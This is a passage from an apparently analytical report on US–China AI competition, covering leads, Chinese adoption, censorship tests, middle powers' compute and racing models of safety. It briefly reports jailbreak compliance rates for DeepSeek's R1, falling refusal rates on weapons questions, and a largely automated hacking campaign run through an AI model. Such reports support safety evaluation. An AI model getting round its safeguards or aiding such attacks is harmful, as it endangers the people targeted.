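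As long as several American companies have similar models, no one company can set the rules for the military, which can buy from a competitor with fewer conditions. If one company pulled far ahead, its refusal would matter more, and the government would be more tempted to compel it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, might let a president monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, though lawyers dispute this.

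People outside the United States have little say whichever side wins. Anthropic's reported condition covered only surveillance inside the country, so it would not have protected them.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic argues that continued US dominance would let American companies take the time to test their models and give Washington more influence over Beijing. It adds that governments hesitate to regulate AI when a rival is close behind.

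There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories have taken fewer precautions than American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to want dangerous abilities to appear first in American models, but it doesn't show that American companies would become more careful if their lead over China grew.

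In Anthropic's own scenario, several American laboratories are at the frontier, and each would still fear losing customers to the others even if China were two years behind. Sullivan and Feldman claim more modestly that the United States could "more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint". But someone would have to impose that restraint, and an executive order of January 2025, which OpenAI quoted approvingly in its advice to the White House, made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance".

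Slowing down for safety also shortens a lead. A country that is 18 months ahead and spends six months on extra testing ends up 12 months ahead, unless its rival slows down too. In Anthropic's scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the United States is giving up little of it for safety.

The evidence that a US lead helps cooperation is mixed. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, so starting talks didn't require a lead of a year or more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory paper from RAND, argues that shared dangers such as misalignment can create the conditions for cooperation. Sullivan, in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attributes cooperation to intensive diplomacy. A commanding lead might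 win larger concessions from Beijing, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself.

The most serious objection to continued US dominance is the risk of abuse of power. Anthropic warns that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. AI could also remove it for an elected government that wants to escape its constraints. Courts and elections make this less likely in the United States, but they work slowly. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran for RAND. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures.

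To guard against this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any government-run AGI project have an expert board legally authorized by Congress to stop the training of new models, as well as a plan for dealing with an attempted power grab from inside. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. Anthropic is probably right that a lead makes caution easier, but without binding rules at home, the companies and the government could use the extra time for almost anything.

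### What could end the lead from within

*AI Global Scenario-Planning* lists power shortages, slow permits and political volatility as risks to the American lead. OpenAI (2025) calculated that the United States contributed 12% of the world's growth in electricity in 2024, while China contributed more than half. JPMorganChase calls energy China's "expanding edge". If waits for grid connections get longer, American companies could buy more chips than anyone else and their lead could still shrink.

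Voters could slow data centre construction further. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres. An index of American-listed chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction from profits. Laboratories that depend on outside investors are more exposed, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long slump would therefore threaten the American advantage in capital, though it might hurt Chinese companies with little revenue at least as much.

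Immigration policy affects the lead more gradually. Anthropic's scenario requires the world's best researchers, many of them trained in China, to keep moving to the United States. Stricter visa rules would send some to Chinese laboratories. Security rules could have a similar effect. If Washington applied an order like June's to foreign nationals inside American companies, it would bar many of the people who build the models from working on them.

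## What would Chinese leadership mean?

China could lead in AI by building the best models, or by putting slightly weaker ones to wider use at home and abroad. China is much closer to the second. Wider use would bring cheaper AI to many countries, squeeze American firms and shift the balance of power fairly slowly. A Chinese lead in models could shift it faster, because Beijing would get each new ability first, including new ways of hacking. Whether either kind of lead would be worse than American leadership depends partly on where people live, since Taiwan has far more to fear than Brazil.

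### The frontier route

China would need at least one large change in its favour to take the lead in models.

| What would have to change | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese factories make enough advanced AI chips | Far off: Huawei's output is a few per cent of Nvidia's, and China can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale |
| Washington loosens its export controls | Moving the other way since November, though the administration is divided |
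| The United States suffers a setback | Partly visible: AI shares have fallen sharply, but the largest companies can still pay for data centres |
| A Chinese laboratory finds a method that needs much less compute | Unpredictable |

In OpenAI's "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", the first three developments happen together, which makes that scenario hard to bring about. Of the four, an American setback is the closest to happening, but it would have to hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, which have less money to fall back on.

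Of the ways China could take the lead, a new training method is the hardest to rule out. Suppose a Chinese laboratory learned to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, the method would give China the equivalent of 1.4 times the American total. Once American companies copied it, the United States would again be ahead by seven to one. To stay ahead, China would have to keep the method secret, use the head start to gain a lasting advantage, or find a method that gains little from extra chips. Chinese laboratories have often published their work, so secrecy would be a change for them.

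Some Chinese developers doubt that they are catching up. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

### The adoption route

China could lead through adoption without a scientific breakthrough. According to JPMorganChase, Washington is betting on the most capable models, while Beijing is betting on deployment at scale, "good enough" open models and exports. Chan adds that China is working on every layer of the technology, from chips to applications.

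China already comes close to meeting two conditions of OpenAI's "China's AI+ World": low cost and models that customers can adapt. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted in August that Kimi K3 ranked third on one ranking, the Vals Index, behind two Anthropic models. Kimi K3 is open-weight and costs much less to run than the leading American models. Chinese companies are also looking for government customers. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* describes Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, offering governments an alternative to OpenAI's programme for countries. According to Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025), OpenAI thinks Z.ai wants to entrench Chinese systems before Western rivals arrive. Because OpenAI competes with Z.ai, its account is better evidence of Z.ai's sales efforts than of government demand for its systems.

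The remaining condition, deployment at scale, is further away because it requires chips. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world on older chips. They can spare them only because China serves its home market partly with American chips, which its companies buy under licence, smuggle in or rent abroad. Nvidia has since stopped its licensed sales, and Washington has restricted large rentals. If both measures last, China will need more of Huawei's chips at home and have fewer to export.

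Chinese models can also spread through American data centres. Chinese developers would then gain users and influence, but this would be a rather weak form of Chinese leadership, because American companies would earn most of the money and Washington could still cut off access to the chips.

### Factories, robots and cheap AI

China would gain more economically from AI than the United States only if AI turns out to be especially useful in factories, which probably requires good robots. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so if AI made factories 10% more productive, it would add about 2.5% to Chinese output and 1% to American output. Services make up nearly 60% of China's economy and about 80% of America's, so a 10% gain there would add about 6% in China and 8% in the United States.

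Chinese industry began adopting AI early. In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counts more than 20 central state-owned industrial companies that began integrating DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release. Chinese researchers have used image analysis to find hairline cracks that human inspectors miss, and BMW has arranged to put Alibaba's Qwen models into cars it builds in China. Announcing an integration is much easier than raising output, though, and Remler accepts that current tools speed up separate tasks but don't yet run whole operations. If robots do work in industry, they will also collect the data about the physical world that many Chinese scientists think AGI requires.

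Poorer countries would benefit from the low prices of Chinese models. In early 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, with prices as low as one-seventeenth those of American equivalents. A model with a lower list price can still cost more to use if it needs more steps to finish a job. CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's R1 for 35% less. Alibaba also offers models small enough to run on a phone, which are useful where internet connections are slow or expensive.

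The same countries could lose more in manufacturing than they gain from cheap models. Many countries first grew richer by employing low-paid workers to make clothes and simple electronics. If Chinese robots can do that work for less, countries such as Ethiopia will find it harder to grow richer the same way.

American laboratories would have to cut their prices or stay clearly better. Suppose a laboratory takes in $50 billion a year, spends $30 billion serving customers and puts the other $20 billion into new models. If it cuts prices by 20% and gains no customers, its revenue falls by $10 billion and its budget for new models halves. Lower prices usually bring in customers, and investors have so far covered large losses, but they might be less willing to do so if a Chinese company gave away a near-equal model a few months after each American release. China could then weaken the American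 lead in models by winning customers first. Chinese companies would have the same problem, since they charge even less and their research also needs funding.

### Military plans, hacking and Taiwan

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants to fight what it calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI helps commanders analyse information and make decisions faster than the enemy. According to Anthropic, PLA strategists see this as a way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it.

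CSET's analysis of procurement records, which Remler cites, shows the PLA adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, with some units starting to use them for intelligence work. About 70% of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership. Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. These contracts and patents show the PLA's aims but are weak evidence of how well its forces could use AI in a war.

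Anthropic expects China to be able to field a new military ability within weeks of a model acquiring it. This seems plausible for hacking but much less so for weapons. Remler points out that large models use too much energy for most weapons, network delays are too long for fast-moving ones, and jamming confuses the sensors. Commanders also have to learn when to trust the software. Remler regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that China can solve, but solving them is likely to take years.

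A lead in AI would benefit Beijing soonest in hacking. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, the government would have had first use of its hacking abilities. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report software flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. A leading Chinese model could therefore give the state a long list of flaws in the world's software before anyone had fixed them.

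Some of the danger doesn't require a Chinese lead. Anthropic caught a group, probably Chinese, using Anthropic's own model for an almost fully automated hacking campaign. The company could intervene because the model ran on servers it controlled, but a developer wouldn't have that control over a downloaded Chinese model. In June, Remler thought Chinese models could help with separate stages of an attack and might reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 during 2026. GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work unaided. Chinese models have probably reached that level, since by October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity scores of American models considerably newer than GPT-5.

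Taiwan would be the most exposed to a Chinese lead. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a system built on DeepSeek that draws up psychological profiles and creates online personas for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy worked with the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against the island. Better models would make such campaigns cheaper, though the documents don't show that they change many minds. If China took the lead by making its own advanced chips, it would also have less to lose from a war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories, while American companies would still depend on those factories.

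### How Washington might respond

CNAS advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal a Chinese AGI, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing one. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that the proposals in the CNAS report, written by a former White House staffer, include espionage, cyber operations and military strikes. The Chinese news site Guancha reported criticism that striking data centres would be "the height of recklessness". It objected that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and would push technological competition towards war.

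Copying is a more promising response than attacking. If China released its best model with open weights, American companies could download it. If China kept the model closed, they would have to work out the method or steal it, but they could then run it on far more chips than China has. A Chinese lead might therefore last only months if it came from a clever method, but it would last longer if it came from better chip factories, because stealing a chip design wouldn't give American companies the factories to make it.

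The advice also weakens Washington's complaints about Chinese distillation and theft. If both governments treat stealing AGI as a reasonable precaution, each will have to guard its laboratories more closely, and scientists in the two countries will find it harder to cooperate on safety.

### Surveillance exports

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance systems in 63 countries and American companies in 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy such technology from China, especially in years of unrest. It did not find the same pattern in American AI exports.

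The technology's effects after it arrives are harder to show. Anthropic says that Chinese exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent, but its paper doesn't document a case. Beraja and colleagues found that imports coincided with a decline in political institutions, but a government may buy cameras because it is becoming more repressive, so the imports may not have caused the decline.

Better language models would make existing monitoring systems more useful. A city can install thousands of cameras and still lack the staff to watch them. Remler reports that SenseTime and iFLYTEK, which specialise in face and voice recognition, have already used DeepSeek's R1 and other models to improve their products. A leaked dataset from a server linked to Baidu contained instructions for sorting online content into 38 categories and giving military, social and political matters the highest priority.

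### Censorship and safeguards in Chinese models

The best measurements of censorship come from CAISI, which asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted how often the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. American models did so in 1.4% to 3.6% of cases. DeepSeek's original R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. In English the figure rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the slant was in the models and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

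Remler concludes that the bias is deepening with each new generation of models. The figures support this for DeepSeek, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later scored about 25% and an Alibaba model about 14%. That looks more like variation between companies than a steady rise. CAISI ran these tests in 2025, and Chinese developers have since replaced all the models tested.

Hosting a Chinese model outside China keeps data from flowing to China but doesn't remove the model's political slant. Researchers found that a DeepSeek model on Microsoft's cloud still followed the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove the slant, but most customers won't go to that trouble. Political training may also affect unrelated work. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1's code was up to 50%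 more likely to contain serious security flaws when the request mentioned a subject sensitive to the party.

More recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers can build safeguards but often fail to carry them over to the next model. An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, found that it failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did. Remler had credited the company's previous model with high refusal rates on harmful biological questions. The tests may not be comparable, but the apparent decline fits an earlier pattern. When Chinese companies moved to models that reason step by step, refusals on one biological test fell from 98% to 6% at Tencent and from 96% to 7% at ByteDance. Refusal rates recovered only after the results became public.

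Remler, who wants tougher action against Chinese AI, wrote the report with funding from Coefficient Giving, which also paid for some of the research behind the chip controls. The test results are more persuasive than the report's broader claim that the party can turn any Chinese company into an instrument of state power. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, but that doesn't show how often the services ask for help or what they get.

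### Does AI favour authoritarian states?

In their "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, Pavel and colleagues imagine that AGI suits China's political system better than America's. Beijing spreads its influence through Latin America, Africa and the Middle East with surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and damages its own growth by trying to do without Chinese goods. The team assumes these premises for the sake of the scenario and doesn't test them.

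**AI could improve central planning.** Soviet planning did worse than markets, although many Western intellectuals feared during the Cold War that it would do better. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could fix some of central planning's weaknesses. AI can help to run a power grid or a city's traffic. But Soviet planners also lacked accurate information, because factory managers misreported what they could produce and nobody knew what people would choose to buy. More computing power doesn't solve that. When Chinese local officials recently tried to plan the AI industry itself, they built data centres with little regard for demand. American companies can also use AI to plan their own supply chains, so it is unclear why the technology would help governments more than firms.

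**AI could give rulers honest advice.** Subordinates tell dictators what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues suppose that an AGI would be loyal and "presumably truthful", which would solve the problem. The censorship tests give some reason for doubt, since Chinese developers train their models to repeat the party's views. Leaders could order an uncensored version for themselves, but it would still depend on reports from officials who have reasons to lie. It might spot inconsistencies in those reports, which would be a real improvement, but a ruler who punishes bad news would have to tolerate hearing it from the AI.

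**AI makes repression easier.** This premise has the best evidence. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that officers could not have managed alone. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a separate paper by Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for ordinary customers. So repression and innovation can support each other, at least in that industry. But a government's hold on power at home doesn't by itself make its country powerful abroad, as North Korea shows.

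The American decline in Pavel and colleagues' scenario depends partly on democracies adapting badly to AI. They point to privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation, all of which slow AI down. The Chinese public is also much more optimistic about AI than the American public. But China restricts AI too. Its authorities have publicised rulings that employers can't dismiss workers just because AI has taken over their jobs, and its regulators require a security assessment before a public AI product launches. Delays in democracies sometimes expose mistakes before they spread, and voters can replace a government that handles unemployment badly. The decline in the scenario also depends partly on protectionism, which a democracy can choose to avoid.

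Together, the premises make a stronger case that AI would help the Communist Party keep power than that it would help China overtake the United States. The scenario also depends on American politics going wrong.

### Would it be worse than American leadership?

China presents its leadership as something other countries would share. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Xi described open-source AI as a public good at the World AI Conference in July 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says he presents China as a collaborator. China's open models are already useful to people who can't afford American ones.

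China's commitment to open models is less certain than it sounds. Asia Society notes that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, even as the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Releasing models openly suits a follower that needs users, but a country with the best model would have more to lose by giving it away.

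Several countries already use both American and Chinese AI technology. Saudi Arabia's Humain is installing American chips, while the state oil company Saudi Aramco has integrated DeepSeek into its operations. Singapore's national AI programme built its Southeast Asian language model on models from Meta and Google before also using Alibaba's Qwen. Such countries are probably best served by two suppliers that have to compete, and a decisive lead by either the United States or China would weaken their position.

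Some people argue that a Chinese lead would differ less from an American one than Americans assume. American companies sell surveillance technology too, and American intelligence agencies can legally collect foreigners' data from American companies. In June, the US government cut foreigners off from two leading models without warning. American models also reflect their builders' values, as Remler acknowledges in describing their "liberal assumptions". People in other countries, such as Kenya, can't vote out either government.

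The best reply is that American power has more checks than Chinese power. Anthropic, for example, took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company that refused a government request could not appeal to an independent court. Journalists and opposition politicians can also expose government abuses at much less risk in the United States than in China. These checks mostly protect Americans, but foreigners benefit when a court or a newspaper stops a programme that also affects them.

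Many of the harms people fear from Chinese leadership would exist without it. Remler argues that Washington should worry about what Chinese models can do, whether or not American ones are better, because a stronger American model doesn't protect a dissident whom a Chinese model has identified. Some of these harms therefore shouldn't count as effects of China moving from second place to first. The harms of that move would be earlier Chinese access to dangerous abilities, greater Chinese influence over other countries' technology, and a more confident PLA.

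China could lead through cheap open models, or through closed models and its own chips. Either route would seriously harm Taiwan, Chinese dissidents and America's allies, but the two would affect countries outside the rivalry very differently. With open models, a country like Kenya might be freer than under American dominance, since it could run the models itself and nobody could switch them off. With closed models and Chinese chips, Kenya would depend on Beijing much as it might otherwise depend on Washington, but no independent court could restrain the Chinese government.

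## What would it mean if no country led?

If no country led, AI would probably be cheaper and governments would have more choice of supplier, but more people could misuse it. How many more depends on who can build or copy the best systems. The term "multipolar" can describe a world with two equal superpowers, half a dozen capable countries, or thousands of groups running the same model. Parity between the United States and China is the easiest of these to reach now. Middle powers are still far behind in compute, and most of their programmes run on American chips.

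### Three forms of a multipolar field

| Form | Scenarios | Cost of building AGI | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China parity | Cold War 2; Anthropic's second scenario | Very high | China can keep up, but few others can afford to |
| Several capable countries | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | High, but rich countries can pay it | Know-how spreads among advanced economies |
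| Wide spread | The Wild Frontier; World Three | Low, or unimportant because people can copy finished models | Very easy |

**Parity.** In "Cold War 2", Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is as expensive to build as frontier models are today, so only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China each try to keep chips and research from the other, and both fail. They end up with roughly equivalent AGI, try to lock other countries into using it, and deploy autonomous ships, aircraft and submarines while they quarrel over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

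In Anthropic's second scenario, China comes close to matching the United States without making enough chips of its own. Its companies obtain American chips, distil American models and use those models to speed up their own research. Chinese military hackers gain access to more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and democracies get no security advantage from developing the technology first. This parity would be fragile because Washington could undo much of it by closing those channels, which both countries have already tried in "Cold War 2".

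**Several capable countries.** In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies then restrict rivals' access to chips and data, agree on common rules, and put AGI to use faster. By the end, the United States has a growing lead.

That outcome depends on two assumptions. The first is that allies will help Washington, which doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. The second is that a fast follower can't get most of the benefit by copying, which Pavel and colleagues admit is unclear. If either fails, the likely result is several countries with comparable AGI, some of them American allies that no longer follow Washington's lead.

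In "The Wild Frontier", AGI spreads widely. Export controls fail, new producers make advanced chips, and powerful models become widely available because developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own ends, and some of the less cautious groups train superintelligence. Governments have to deal with all this at once, and they lose power to everyone else.

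Copying is also easy in Sullivan and Feldman's World Three, but they focus on how the United States should respond. They recommend that it "race defensively", staying at the frontier while strengthening its infrastructure and its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. They think chip controls would be useless if China had built a good alternative to American chips, but could still give the United States more time if copying was easy because of theft or distillation.

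Advanced AI could spread widely even if it costs billions of dollars to train, because a model costs almost nothing to copy once its weights are public. Something like this already happens with open-weight models, which in October were six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview in about March 2027, as scaling01 estimated, and its developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips could run a model of roughly that ability.

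### Can middle powers join?

Europe has the largest plans. In July the European Commission invited companies to bid for seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's current network of 19 AI data centres, and the Commission wants them running by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*). But only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed at the launch (Alina Maria Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and the sites will use American chips.

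On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. The Commission has so far promised only to review the idea, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). A group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September. Europe's share is now about 5%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. Tripling that share will take much more than tripling capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If the world's total grows fivefold by 2030, Europe will need 15 times its present capacity to reach the target.

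For comparison, Google's quarter of the world's AI compute is equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

| Owner or programme | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Equivalent of about 5 million H100s | Held at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | Probably under 4 million H100s' worth | In use at the end of 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | At least 700,000 chips | Planned for mid-2028 |
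| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips | Planned through 2028, two-thirds for American operators |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 chips | Nvidia announced the supply in October 2025 |
| India's government programme | About 38,000 chips | Available by late 2025 |
| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 chips | Financed in March 2026 |

The newest chips do the work of several H100s, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But each chip in the gigafactories would have to do the work of about seven H100s for all seven sites combined to match the computing power Google had in 2025. The best chips may be that fast by 2028, but Google will have bought many of them too.

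Google is a demanding standard, though, because it also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average of under 1.3 million H100s' worth of compute each in 2025. Even if each gigafactory chip did the work of only two H100s, a single European laboratory using all seven sites would have more than that average, though the three companies will probably have far more by 2028 than they did in 2025. A 15% share of the world's compute would also equal Segal's figure for China in May 2025, which was enough to keep Chinese laboratories within a year of the frontier.

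Part of Europe's problem is that it has so few developers to use the chips. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* finds only one European laboratory, the French company Mistral, with enough work for a site this large. So the gigafactories will probably serve many smaller customers. That would help European businesses, but it wouldn't concentrate enough compute to train a frontier model.

In late October, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). That shows a European company can build very large models, but parameter count is weak evidence of quality. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out plans for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which the company would finance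 through multi-year commitments from large European customers. Mistral also announced that it would host other developers' open models, beginning with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. So its European customers can run a Chinese model on American chips. They gain control over where their data goes, which is a large part of what they mean by sovereignty, but they still depend on foreign suppliers for the model and the hardware.

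The other middle powers have different strengths. The Gulf states have money and energy, but American companies will use much of the computing capacity that the Gulf states are building. India's stock of chips is small for a country of its size. Japan has promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by 2030 and backs Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which gives Seoul control over a component that every maker of advanced AI chips needs.

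These countries are more likely to matter as suppliers and users of AI than as frontier developers. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Snabe seems to partly accept this, since much of the blueprint is about adoption in six sectors, including health, transport and robotics. A third country could still reach the frontier if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, but then many other countries could probably reach it too.

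### Lower prices and duplicated costs

Buyers would benefit from parity. A government that can choose between two equally good systems doesn't have to pay a premium for either, and a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026 would do it much less harm. It would lose this advantage if the superpowers forced it to choose. If Washington sold chips only to countries that kept out Chinese AI, for example, a government would have real bargaining power only until it signed the agreement.

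In World Three, Sullivan and Feldman expect many AI companies to fail because investors won't fund breakthroughs that rivals copy at once. The survivors would have the best business models, but not necessarily the best AI. If private investors withdrew, governments would have to fund the next generation of models or progress would slow.

Several national programmes would also duplicate one another's work. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train. If a billion people use it, training costs $10 per user. If five countries each train their own model for 200 million users, they spend $50 billion in total, or $50 per user. The extra $40 billion would make them less dependent on a foreign supplier, which some governments would think worth the money. They could get some of the same protection for much less by adapting an open-weight model.

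Markets may not split this neatly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI stack "fanciful at best". He cites the American company Perplexity, which has offered its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot.

### More balance, and more people who can do harm

Parity in AI would make two nuclear powers less afraid that one will soon be able to disarm the other. In a paper for a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could even increase stability. Pavel and colleagues are more worried about parity. In their "Cold War 2" scenario, neither government fully understands how the other's autonomous weapons make decisions, so either could mistake an accident for an attack.

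The risk of disaster rises as more actors gain access to AGI. Suppose each actor has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The yearly risk of at least one disaster is then about 2% with two actors, 5% with five, and 63% with 100. Deterrence would lower the risk from governments, which have territory and populations to lose, but it would do much less against a criminal group that nobody can identify.

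Pavel and colleagues compare "The Wild Frontier" with the 1960s, when many Americans expected nuclear weapons to spread to a large number of countries. Only nine have them today. But a country that wants a bomb has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide, whereas a leaked model takes a few hours to download. Running a very large model still takes a lot of hardware, so hardware may be the best remaining place for governments to intervene.

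In Pavel and colleagues' scenario of a coalition of democracies, AGI spreads to several countries without destabilising them because defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones. Businesses and public services use AGI to protect themselves cheaply. The scenario assumes that the technology will allow defence to keep pace, and this assumption affects the outcome more than the number of countries with AGI does.

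### Blocs or a patchwork

If the United States and China were equal, each could try to build a bloc with its own chips, models and rules, but a patchwork of partial agreements seems more likely, at least for commercial AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts "fragmented governance", with rival countries coexisting under different arrangements for different kinds of AI. Engineers and companies would keep agreeing on technical standards and safety protocols for commercial systems, while governments developed military and intelligence systems in secret. Max expects the two kinds of AI to stay fairly separate, so cooperation on chatbot safety tests would do little to build trust over weapons.

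Max cites Europe's trade with Russia, which continued for years while political relations got worse. The example is less comforting than it seems, because much of that trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Commercial cooperation lasts as long as governments allow it, and the United States, which already treats advanced chips as a security matter, could do the same with models.

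The evidence from 2026 suggests overlapping partnerships more than two blocs. Indonesia and Brazil joined the Shanghai-based AI organisation while American chips remained central to their AI plans, and the Paris Call included six governments and American companies but not the American government. None of these arrangements is very binding, so stricter ones could still divide countries into blocs.

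### Does close competition make AI less safe?

Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate.

A well-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports part of this. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus *s* wins, so caution slows a team down.

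Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *D*. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility: at 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just under *s* − *D*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It is therefore content to stay behind only if

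*s* ≤ *D*/*e*

With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and hostility of *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility raises that to 0.6. At parity, *D* is zero, and any hostility drives safety to zero. The result is extreme because the model has a single prize and no second chances. In a contest with no fixed end, a company that loses one round can compete in the next.

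Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and quotes another result from the same paper. When teams know only their own skill, adding competitors increases the danger if risk-taking matters more than skill, but can reduce it if skill matters more. This is a good reason not to assume that every new competitor increases the danger, but it is less relevant to Anthropic's claim, which is about the size of the lead.

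The evidence is mixed on whether close competition makes developers less cautious. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. The same month, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months in 2026 while competing closely with OpenAI.

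Competition seems to make companies hurry. But since American companies already compete closely with one another, Chinese parity would probably add less pressure on them than Anthropic suggests. It might have more effect on Washington, where politicians who oppose safety rules could point to China as an equal competitor.

Parity could also make it easier for the two governments to agree on limits. A country far ahead gives up a lot by stopping, and a country far behind would be agreeing to stay there, but two level countries would give up about the same amount. Shared dangers can also help, as Root argues. Sullivan and Feldman think the greater danger in World Three could make a US–China deal more viable, though still difficult to enforce. Anthropic, by contrast, believes talks go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Pavel and colleagues assume that rivalry leaves little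 room for coordination in "Cold War 2".

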